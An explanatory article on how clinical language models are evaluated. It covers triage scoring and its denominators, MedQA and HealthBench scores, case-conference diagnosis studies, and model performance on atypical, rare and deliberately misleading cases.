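# Clinical language models on textbook cases, atypical cases and real patients

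## Vignettes, consultations and how medical answers are scored

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to what users type. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, and health has become one of the most common topics people ask them about, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Healthcare providers are also exploring the models as a first point of contact for patients and as assistants to doctors.

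Clinical language models answer medical exam questions and written test cases very well. They often do worse when the case is unusual, when someone has to ask questions to get the facts, or when a person without medical training has to use the advice. Explaining this drop in accuracy requires knowing what happens in a medical consultation and how much of it each kind of test covers.

### One patient, step by step

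*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (University of Oxford, 2026) announces a randomised study that used invented patients. One is a young man who develops a sudden, severe headache after a night out with friends. His neck is stiff and he cannot bear the light. The doctors who wrote the case had a subarachnoid haemorrhage in mind, a bleed into the space around the brain.

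*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (US National Academies, 2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle that starts before the patient seeks advice. He feels that something is wrong, considers it and decides whether to tell anyone. The report notes that he has much of the information a doctor needs, including his past health, his medicines and how the symptoms developed. He may mention a headache and a late night but leave out that the pain came on suddenly, because he has no reason to know that this matters.

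So the adviser asks questions, which doctors call history-taking, such as whether the pain peaked within seconds or built up over hours, and whether he has had one like it before. A clinician can also examine him, order a scan or ring a colleague, but a chatbot usually has only his typed words.

The adviser uses the answers to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Here the list might include migraine, meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage. Each new fact changes the probabilities, so the adviser revises the list while gathering facts and keeps judging whether there is enough information to stop.

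Triage is deciding how urgently he needs care. It ends in a disposition, which is the recommended level and timing of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The disposition does not depend only on which diagnosis is most likely. According to Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for healthcare professionals, most people with a sudden, very severe headache do not have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, but doctors should still investigate a suspected one because urgent diagnosis allows treatment that prevents a second bleed. A good adviser may well think migraine is more likely and still send the man to hospital tonight. The adviser then has to explain this, including the uncertainty, and the man may still decide to sleep it off instead of going.

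The same man could also be described in a vignette, a short written patient case in which a clinician has already selected the relevant facts. It might read, "A man of 20 has a sudden severe headache, a stiff neck and an aversion to light. What is the diagnosis?" The writer has already noticed and reported the symptoms, asked the necessary questions, and left out the distracting detail of the night with friends. The model supplies the differential diagnosis and perhaps a disposition, and nobody has to act on either.

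Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support*, collect researchers' complaints about the vignettes used to test symptom checkers, the apps and websites that suggest causes and next steps to laypeople. Clinicians mostly write the cases after the diagnosis, and often the laboratory results, are known, and many cases come from textbooks. A vignette can still require the reader to pick out what matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the paper behind the Oxford announcement, by adding lifestyle details and past illnesses that the case did not need.

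A vignette score also depends on who types the case into the tool. In most of the studies that Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, that person was a clinician, who may describe a symptom differently than a patient would. When a tool asks about something the vignette leaves out, clinicians tend to fill the gap from experience, while laypeople guess or skip the question. With only a few typists per study, these differences do not average out, a problem that Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examine in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*.

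### Scoring ten cases

Suppose a model reads ten vignettes. For each one, it lists possible diagnoses in its own words (a free-text answer) and picks one of three dispositions (a forced-choice answer): emergency care, non-emergency care from a doctor, or self-care at home. Kopka and Feufel recommend these three as a common scale. The reference answer is the one that counts as correct for scoring. All the cases and results in this example are invented.

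| Case | Reference diagnosis | Its place on the model's list | Reference disposition | Model's disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 3rd | Emergency | Non-emergency |
| 2 | Heart attack | 1st | Emergency | Emergency |
| 3 | Clot in the lung | 2nd | Emergency | Emergency |
| 4 | Appendicitis | 1st | Emergency | Emergency |
| 5 | Urinary infection | 1st | Non-emergency | Non-emergency |
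| 6 | Anaemia | 4th | Non-emergency | Self-care |
| 7 | Gallstones | 1st | Non-emergency | Emergency |
| 8 | Common cold | 1st | Self-care | Self-care |
| 9 | Hay fever | 1st | Self-care | Non-emergency |
| 10 | Tension headache | Not listed | Self-care | Non-emergency |

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. The correct diagnosis is first in six of the ten cases, so top-1 accuracy is 60%. Top-3 accuracy adds cases 1 and 3, for 80%, and top-5 adds case 6, for 90%. Researchers choose k and often report several values. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021) reports how often the right diagnosis came first, how often it was in the top five and how often it appeared at all. Case 1 counts as correct at k = 3 because the man's bleed is on the list,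 but the model still told him to book an appointment.

Disposition accuracy is the share of cases in which the recommended disposition matches the reference answer. The model gets cases 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 right, for an accuracy of 50%. Random guessing would score about 33% on this scale and 20% on a five-step scale, so scores from different scales cannot be compared directly.

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the reference answer, which happened in cases 1 and 6 (20%). Over-triage means recommending more urgent care, which happened in cases 7, 9 and 10 (30%). Some evaluators also count advice as "safe" if it is at least as urgent as the reference, which gives 80% here. Sending all ten patients to the emergency department would score 100% on safety but 40% on disposition accuracy.

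### What the rate divides by

The percentages above divide by all ten cases. Other denominators are just as defensible, and for under-triage they give different answers:

- Among the four true emergencies, the model under-triaged one: 25%.
- Among the seven cases that anyone could under-triage (advice for a self-care case cannot go any lower), it under-triaged two: 29%.
- Among the six patients whom it kept away from emergency care, one was an emergency: 17%.

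The mix of cases matters as much. Adding thirty colds to the table, all answered correctly, raises disposition accuracy from 50% to 87.5% and lowers under-triage over all cases from 20% to 5%, but the model still misses one emergency in four. This is a good reason to want separate accuracy figures for each level of urgency, as Kopka and Feufel do, along with a case mix that resembles the tool's actual users. The first systematic test of symptom checkers, in 2015, used 15 emergencies, 15 non-emergencies and 15 self-care cases, an even split that no real population of users has.

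Excluding unanswered cases can also make a model look better. If the model gave no disposition for case 1 and the evaluator dropped the case, accuracy would rise to 56% (5 of 9) and under-triage would fall to 11% (1 of 9).

Trauma medicine has long used these rates, and the two formulas can give very different results on real patients. Hospitals decide whether to call out a full trauma team for each incoming patient. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) followed five Swedish hospitals through a change in the call-out rules. Under the old rules, 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team. Under-triage was 4.8% as a share of all 1,037 patients who did not get the full team, most of them lightly hurt, and 53.8% as a share of the 93 severely injured patients. The new rules roughly halved the number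 of partial call-outs, which shrank the larger denominator. The rate among patients without a full team rose to 7.1%, while the rate among severely injured patients fell to 49.4%, though neither change was statistically significant.

A triage target therefore means little without a formula. The American College of Surgeons wants under-triage below 5% and over-triage below 35%, according to *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children. Critics say the usual formula understates under-triage wherever minor injuries dominate. Over-triage also depends on the formula. *Calculating trauma triage precision* defines under-triage as a share of the patients with major trauma, and over-triage as a share of the patients who got the trauma team. By that definition, over-triage in the invented table is 25%, because one of the four patients the model sent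 to emergency care did not need it.

### Who sets the reference answer

Suppose a second panel of doctors reviews the ten cases and judges that the gallstones were bad enough for hospital and the tension headache warranted a doctor's visit. Disposition accuracy rises from 50% to 70% and over-triage falls from 30% to 10%, although the model's output is the same.

Kopka and Feufel found studies that based their reference answers on one physician, several physicians, recordings of telephone triage, or the researchers' own judgement. They recommend having two panels rate the cases independently and then resolve their differences through discussion. Bean and colleagues had three doctors revise each case until they agreed on the disposition. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. The researchers combined those lists and counted any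 condition on them as correct. Pooling allows for differences between doctors, but it also makes it easier for an answer to count as correct.

Some cases may not have one right answer. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, observe that a vignette usually describes the first appearance of a complaint, when the diagnosis might depend on a scan or blood test that nobody has done yet. Using a later confirmed diagnosis as the reference brings in hindsight, even though it looks firmer. If the young man's scan turns out clean and he had a migraine, scoring by outcome would count "go to the emergency department" as over-triage, while a panel that judged only what anyone could know that night would mark it correct.

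The difficulty is greatest for atypical presentations, in which a disease appears without its usual signs or with signs that suggest something else. For example, some people with a subarachnoid haemorrhage have only mild or vague symptoms. Kopka and Feufel note that symptom-checker evaluations do not specifically include such cases, and expect that establishing a reliable reference answer for them will be hard.

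### From exam question to clinical trial

Studies differ in how much of the consultation they leave to the model and the patient. An exam question supplies the facts and usually the candidate answers. It can show that a model has the medical knowledge and can apply it to tidy facts, but not that the model would have thought of the right condition unprompted. A vignette with free-text answers gives the model no candidate answers, and researchers can run hundreds of such vignettes cheaply, but a clinician has still chosen the facts.

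Tests that use a simulated patient include history-taking. An actor or a second language model plays the patient from a script, and the model under test has to ask questions. The weakness of this method is that the simulated patient has the whole case to hand. Bean and colleagues told their patient model to use lay language and not to invent symptoms. A real person with a pounding headache forgets some details and volunteers irrelevant ones.

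The next design gives lay people a scripted case and has them consult the model as though the symptoms were their own. Researchers can randomly assign some participants to use their usual sources instead, so this is the first design that can show whether a model improves people's decisions. However, participants don't feel the pain and fear of a real illness, and people may ask differently about their own health, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University cautions in The Star.

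Real patients bring their own symptoms, and for safety the early studies put a clinician in charge of their care. Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024), in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, studied people who had come to an emergency centre. The treating clinician can supply the reference answer. This design excludes people who stayed at home, and it cannot show what the patients would have done with the tool alone.

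Only a randomised trial in routine care compares what happens to patients with and without the tool. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they need a great many patients to detect a difference in missed emergencies, which are rare. Developers may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. If the result is disappointing, researchers can't tell which step of the consultation failed unless someone reads the transcripts. Kopka and Feufel propose using vignettes first to weed out poor tools, then a study with users, and then clinical trials in phases, as for a new drug.

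### Brittleness and interaction failure

Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, call one way that automation fails "brittleness". David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, has written about it since 1987. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, he describes it as "a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge system boundaries". A brittle medical model performs well on familiar cases but much worse, often without warning, on unfamiliar ones.

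A model can score lower on harder cases without being brittle. Suppose a set of headache cases is sorted into four groups by how far they depart from the textbook picture. If a model's accuracy across the groups is 90%, 84%, 77% and 70%, it declines gradually, and doctors' accuracy might well do the same. If its accuracy is 90%, 89%, 88% and 45%, the model is brittle, which is more dangerous if it sounds as confident in the last group as in the first. A test with only two groups, typical and atypical, cannot distinguish these patterns. A test that doesn't also give the cases to doctors cannot show whether the atypical ones were harder for everybody.

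Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, also distinguishes robustness, the ability to absorb a wider range of disruptions, from graceful extensibility, the ability to keep functioning when something challenges the system. More training on unusual headaches would make a model more robust, but its performance could still collapse on the next unfamiliar kind. A model with graceful extensibility, faced with a headache that fits no known pattern, would ask more questions, state that it cannot tell, or refer the patient to a doctor. Woods adds that systems are more brittle than their owners realise, because the people around them keep making up for the shortfalls. Attentive doctors in a clinic can hide a model's brittleness by correcting its mistakes, which a patient using it alone at home is less likely to do.

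Interaction failure is a separate kind of error, in which facts or advice get lost between user and model, although the model answers correctly when it has the full case. Researchers can check for it by giving the same model the complete vignette. If the model then names the haemorrhage and tells the man to go to hospital, it had the medical knowledge and the error arose in the conversation. One run is weak evidence because a model can answer the same text differently each time; Bean and colleagues gave each full case to each model sixty times.

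Information can be lost in either direction. The man may never mention that the pain was sudden, or the model may list a haemorrhage among several possibilities and he may settle on migraine. Calling this an interaction failure does not blame him. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and a doctor who never asked how the headache began would have made a mistake.

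## Medical exams and published case reports

Licensing exams leave out more of the consultation than any other test of a medical model, and scores on them have risen the most. Doctors in the United States must pass the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise, and researchers could use its existing multiple-choice questions to test models.

### MedQA

Most studies use a collection called MedQA. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered its 12,723 English-language questions from real exams and mock tests that anyone could read online, and set aside 1,273 of them for testing. They deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four, so guessing scores about 25%.

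One exam question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but, when asked about recent travel, admits to unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. He has diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His urine contains white blood cells, a sign of inflammation, but a culture grows nothing. The choices for the most likely cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer is chlamydia. To choose it, the reader has to ignore the diabetes and the arthritis and see that white cells with a negative culture suggest an infection that ordinary cultures miss.

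In 2020, researchers tested a pair of programs on such questions. One searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages, and the other used them to pick an option. The best version scored 36.7%. Large language models can answer without searching textbooks because they have already trained on huge amounts of text, including medical text. Codex, which OpenAI built for writing computer code, reached 60.2% in 2022, according to *From Small to Large* (2026), roughly the pass mark, which is usually put at about 60%. Researchers had shown it five worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step. Google's Med-PaLM, which was tuned for medical questions, scored about 67% at the end of 2022, and GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023.

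Later gains came partly from longer reasoning and partly from extra tools. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) lists 2024 scores of 91% for Google's Med-Gemini, which searched the web when it was uncertain, and 96% for the best general-purpose model. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests and found that more reasoning usually helps. Turning up the reasoning setting on two of OpenAI's open models improved their scores on almost every test.

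*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports the highest recent score, 96.86% for GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026. The model missed 40 of 1,273 questions, and its score was less than a percentage point above the best result of 2024.

MedQA therefore no longer separates the best models. Vals AI's *MedQA*, an independent ranking, has stopped adding new models for this reason. The top three in its last update, in April 2026, were o1 at 96.52%, GPT 5.1 at 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 96.37%, so first and third place are about two questions apart. Some of the remaining mistakes may be errors in the answer key.

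MedQA still separates weaker models from stronger ones. In the October runs, the weakest system, a small model called Kev 4B, scored 67.71%. Harder question sets also leave much room for improvement. The models that Warner and colleagues tested averaged 78.4% on MedQA but only 23.6% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. *From Small to Large* shows that scores on two other familiar tests haven't risen as MedQA scores have. On MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical entrance exams, the best model still trails human experts. On PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, the best score of 2026 is 81.6%, against 81.2% for GPT-4 in 2023. Since models have improved on other tests, this lack of progress may have as much to do with the answer key as with the medicine.

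Some evaluators no longer use licensing exams. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, for example, contains none and gives more weight to long patient records and office tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index with a score of 58.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test models in something closer to a conversation. The model writes the next reply in each of 5,000 realistic health dialogues. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote marking criteria for each dialogue, more than 48,000 in total.

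The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an independent reimplementation, explains the scoring with the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, and she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for covering safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. Another language model, the grader, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

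The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. A reply that does everything right gets 22 out of 22. One that ignores the needles and makes up a test result gets 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 out of 22, or 36%. A very bad reply can score below zero. The main reported score is the average over all dialogues.

In OpenAI's own paper, its o3 model scored 60% overall and 32% on a subset of 1,000 hard dialogues. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%. Physicians helped by models from April 2025 scored 48%, and those models alone scored 49%. The 13% is a doubtful measure of medical skill because completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria. A doctor who types "you need to be seen today" may have given the right advice and still miss most of the points.

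HealthBench scores also depend on the grader, so scores from different graders shouldn't be compared. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 and found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Inspect Evals used a cheaper grader, GPT-4o mini, on a sample of 250 dialogues, and o3's score dropped to 50.5%. The standard error was about 2 points, so the choice of dialogues is unlikely to explain the whole drop. On the hard subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was higher in the rerun, at 20.5% compared with 2% in OpenAI's paper.

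The successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and covers clinicians' use of language models for consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately trying to expose weaknesses, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The physicians compared with the model had unlimited time and internet access. The September 2026 scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* are adjusted for length, which should reduce the reward for padding.

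| Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Physicians | 43.7 | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | OpenAI |
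| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | OpenAI |

All the numbers in this table come from OpenAI, which built the test, ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade them. The September figures are each model's best result at any reasoning setting, so they may not be strictly comparable with April's. The data are open, and anyone can repeat the test.

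The ranking has some outside support. Warner and colleagues also found GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 ahead on open-ended medical tasks, where they mostly paired an OpenAI grader with one from Google or xAI.

### Case conferences

Exam questions test what every new doctor should know. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) publishes much harder cases from the case conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital. In each one, an expert receives the history and first test results of a patient with a puzzling illness and reasons towards a diagnosis, which pathology then confirms. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s.

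For *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), Google's researchers started with 326 conference cases and dropped 23 that were mainly about treatment. From the rest, they removed the final diagnosis, the expert's discussion and any later scans or biopsies. They also left out the images and laboratory tables from admission, because their model could only read text. The model's ten suggested diagnoses included the correct one in 59.1% of cases, against 33.6% for clinicians who worked on the same cases without help.

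A year later, OpenAI's o1-preview did better. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), it listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases and put it first in 52%. On 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4. Two physicians marked the answers and agreed on 84% of the cases, so differences of a few points between studies may come from the markers. They also judged that the model chose the right next test in 87.5% of cases, but this result is weaker because their agreement on it was poor once corrected for chance (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

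*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) introduces Dr. CaBot, a system that writes and narrates a whole conference presentation from the opening case description. In 46 of 62 blinded trials, physicians guessed wrongly whether CaBot or a doctor had written a differential diagnosis, which is evidence about style more than accuracy. A tougher test used the referral notes of 72 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose illness other doctors could not explain. CaBot identified the working diagnosis for 50 patients (69%).

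Comparisons between models and doctors are often indirect. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd points out that the doctors' scores came from earlier publications in five of the six experiments in the o1-preview study. The exception was a comparison on real emergency-department cases. allenlimd also argues that marking schemes that reward long lists favour the model, especially when there is little information to narrow the list down. Top-10 accuracy has this problem because a model can easily fill all ten places, while a doctor may list only the four conditions worth acting on. o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list 26 percentage points more often than it ranked it first, which is a rough measure of how much the long list adds to its score.

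### How a high score can mislead

The most obvious worry is leakage, meaning that the test items were in the model's training data. The MedQA questions were online before anyone made them into a benchmark, and the published benchmark includes the answers. Case conferences appear in a famous journal that other publications discuss. A model may therefore be partly recalling an answer.

Researchers can check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on items from before and after its training data ends. The o1-preview study found 79.8% accuracy on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but only about a quarter of the cases were new, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result also does not apply to MedQA, where the questions are older and the scores are much closer to 100%.

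Answer options can also hint at the correct answer. The options for the man back from Cancun leave out gonorrhoea, which a doctor would consider in a man with these symptoms, but include lupus and tuberculosis, which few doctors would rank among the most likely diagnoses.

Models can also react to features of the answer options that have nothing to do with medicine and shouldn't matter to someone who knows the answer. Warner and colleagues shuffled the answers, which changed the scores of mostly smaller models but also some of the best. On one small test, Grok 4's results varied by 11 points between shuffled runs and by only 2 when the order stayed the same. On another set of questions, shuffling the answers and adding a fifth, wrong option lowered many models' scores, sometimes by a lot.

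As in any vignette, somebody has already selected the facts, including the trip that the man mentioned only when asked. Case conferences contain more irrelevant detail, but a case's inclusion implies that the patient has an unusual disease with a definite diagnosis. A model that always favored rare diagnoses would do well on these cases but badly in general practice.

### Should exam benchmarks go?

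In *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer argued that the field should stop relying on medical exams as benchmarks. They note that a licensing exam checks the baseline knowledge a person needs before they may practise, a point that *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), a position paper Raji co-wrote, also stresses. Human candidates bring other abilities that the exam takes for granted, such as talking to a patient, and they go on to years of supervised work. A pass is decent evidence about a person because those things usually come with it, but nobody has shown that they do for a language model.

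Raji says in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that tests which misrepresent the task hide failures that appear only in use, and that deciding to deploy on such evidence "leads to a lot of hubris". She would rather interview clinicians about how they work, collect the questions that people type into pilot versions, and have experts try to break the system. Only about 5% of evaluations of language models in health care have used real patient records. Bean and colleagues' randomised study supports Raji's objection, since exam-style scores did not predict how well lay users did with the same models.

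The strongest argument for keeping exams is that a bad result would be informative. When OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI search tool for doctors, announced a perfect score on the USMLE in 2025, many people shared it as proof of ability. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrealistic or treated the result as a weakness to fix if the tool had done badly. The second reaction seems right, because a model that does not know which infections an ordinary urine culture misses is unlikely to advise the man from Cancun well.

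Exams are also inexpensive to run, they don't need a grader model whose judgments could affect the scores, and MedQA has used the same questions since 2020. They are still a poor way to rank the leading models or to decide that one is ready for patients. But exam scores are useful to a hospital choosing a small model to run on its own computers to keep records private, because the candidates' scores range from below 70% to above 86%.

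## Atypical presentations and altered exam questions

Exam writers mostly describe patients who look like the textbook. Real patients often don't, and a case can differ from a standard exam question in four ways. A common disease may lack its main sign, as when someone has a heart attack without chest pain. The patient may have a rare disease, which can look exactly as the books describe it but which few doctors have seen. A detail may be misleading, such as a blood-thinning drug that suggests a bleed the patient does not have. Or an examiner may change a familiar question so that it has a different correct answer, which leaves the patient as typical as before but makes a memorised answer wrong. A model can handle one of these and fail at another, so a single score for "atypical cases" is not very informative.

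### A heart attack without chest pain

Suppose a woman of 78 with diabetes suddenly becomes breathless and sweaty but has no chest pain. Among 1,000 patients like her in an emergency department, say that 100 are having a heart attack and 900 have something else, such as a chest infection. Say also that 40% of the heart attacks in this group cause no chest pain, and that 80% of the patients with other conditions have no chest pain either. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

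Then 40 of the heart-attack patients have no pain, and so do 720 of the others. The woman is one of these 760 people, so her chance of having a heart attack is 40 in 760. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3%

The missing pain has cut the probability from 10% to about 5%, which is a long way from ruling a heart attack out.

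Heart attacks are very rare in young men, say 1 in 1,000 of those in the same department. If 90% of those heart attacks cause chest pain, and 30% of the other young men also have chest pain, then a man of 25 who does have chest pain has a 0.3% probability of a heart attack (0.0009 / 0.3006).

An adviser that only matches patterns compares each patient with the textbook heart attack, so it flags the man because he resembles it more closely. An adviser that also weighs base rates, meaning how common the disease is among people like the patient, puts the woman's risk about 18 times higher than his. The base rate has to come from the right group, though. If the adviser used a rate of 1% for adults in general, the woman's probability would come out at 0.5%, and she might go home.

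A heart attack isn't the most likely diagnosis for either patient. A model that put a chest infection first on the woman's list would usually be right. But if missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as testing someone needlessly, it is worth testing anyone whose probability is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. The woman is above that line. (In practice both patients would get an electrocardiogram, a heart tracing that takes minutes.)

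Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that language models are badly suited to this kind of decision. Developers first train a model to continue text with probable words and then to give replies that people like, and neither step teaches it that missing a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. This worry is plausible, but medical text is full of advice about ruling out dangerous causes first, so whether models have absorbed that advice needs to be measured.

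### Common diseases without their usual signs

Doctors have trouble with these cases too. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, a review, cites one study in which atypical presentations played a part in 31.1% of diagnostic errors, and a systematic review in which they were the strongest and most consistent predictor of a missed diagnosis. So some drop in a model's accuracy on them is to be expected.

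The best-known test of a language model on such cases, *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024), is now old. It used 25 vignettes from a Japanese medical journal about real patients with common diseases whom doctors had at first misdiagnosed. Two physicians sorted the cases into four grades, from nearly typical to very atypical. In March 2024 the researchers gave ChatGPT each full case in Japanese and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses.

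| Grade | Cases | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearly typical) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (very atypical) | 6 | 0 | 1 |

These counts come from the paper's case-by-case list. Its summary table gives four instead of five for the top-five result in grade 1, but the list matches the overall figure of 11 out of 25. ChatGPT ranked the correct diagnosis first for an ectopic pregnancy and second for a heart attack in a woman of 55. It missed appendicitis in a man of 45 and a torn aorta in a man of 60, both in the most atypical grade.

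Top-1 accuracy was only 12%, but this is limited evidence that the model is weak, because doctors had already misdiagnosed these cases once and no doctors worked through them under the same conditions. Each grade also contains few cases, so a single case in grade 4 changes that grade's accuracy by 17 percentage points. When the researchers merged the four grades into two, the difference in top-5 accuracy was only just statistically significant (P = 0.048). Still, this is one of the few studies to grade atypicality instead of splitting cases into typical and atypical.

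### Rare diseases

A rare disease can have clear signs and still be hard to diagnose because so few patients have it. Suppose one patient in 100,000 with a given complaint has the disease, and a certain sign appears in 95% of people who have the disease and 0.1% of people who don't. The sign is 950 times as common in people with the disease, but a patient with the sign still has less than a 1% chance of having the disease. An adviser that names the disease whenever the sign appears will be wrong more than 99 times in 100, while one that never considers the disease will miss every case.

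The good results of o1-preview and Dr. CaBot on puzzling cases suggest that large models know a lot about rare diseases. But tests of rare diseases tend to remove the difficulty of recognizing that a case is unusual, because anyone reading such a case already knows to look for something strange.

Evidence from ordinary care is limited and comes from older software. *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* studied 381 walk-in patients who visited a Japanese outpatient clinic between 2019 and 2022 and were admitted to hospital within 30 days. They had used an AI symptom checker that was not a language model. Its list of ten diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 45.1% of all patients, but for under 30% of those with uncommon diseases and under 30% of those with atypical presentations. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly over the three years.

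It's unclear how much of this carries over to language models, which are trained on far more text about rare diseases than a symptom checker's database holds. Sivanathan and colleagues give some reason for caution, citing work showing that models' robustness falls most on the rarest and most ambiguous clinical terms. A convincing test would mix a few patients with rare diseases among hundreds of ordinary patients, have doctors and models read every case, and count both false alarms and missed diagnoses.

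### Misleading details

In psychology, the Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar cue triggers a habitual solution and stops people from seeing a better one. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) presents mARC-QA (Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in language models. The set includes only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a medical graduate. In 53 of the 100, one option is to seek more information.

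One question describes a lethargic man of 40 with "Nobrain syndrome", an invented condition in which the brain is completely absent. He takes warfarin and aspirin, which thin the blood, and a recording of his brain waves lacks the normal rhythm. GPT-4o chose to give plasma and vitamin K to reverse the blood thinner, because he might be bleeding inside his skull. The correct answer is to take more history. Warfarin raises the odds of a brain bleed, but the probability is zero in someone without a brain, and under Bayes' rule no other evidence can raise a probability of zero.

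In the first round of tests, with models available in December 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50% and o1 scored 48%. Most other models did worse, and some did no better than guessing. Five physicians averaged 66%.

A year later, several of the same researchers repeated the test on newer models. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, found that Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, while GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast were statistically indistinguishable from the physicians. The researchers set every reasoning model to its highest effort, and models without a reasoning mode still did poorly. Some of the odder mistakes also disappeared. In a case about an injured child whose arm had been amputated below the elbow, o1 had chosen to recheck his blood pressure on his forehead, which is impossible. GPT-5.1 rejected that option.

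On this test, the best model went from 16 points below the doctors to 9 points above them. I would not put much weight on the 9-point lead, because there were only five doctors and the confidence interval for their average runs from 55% to 75%. The questions and answers have also been public since February 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. The doctors got a third of the questions wrong on a test meant for medical graduates, so either the questions misled them too or some of the official answers are debatable.

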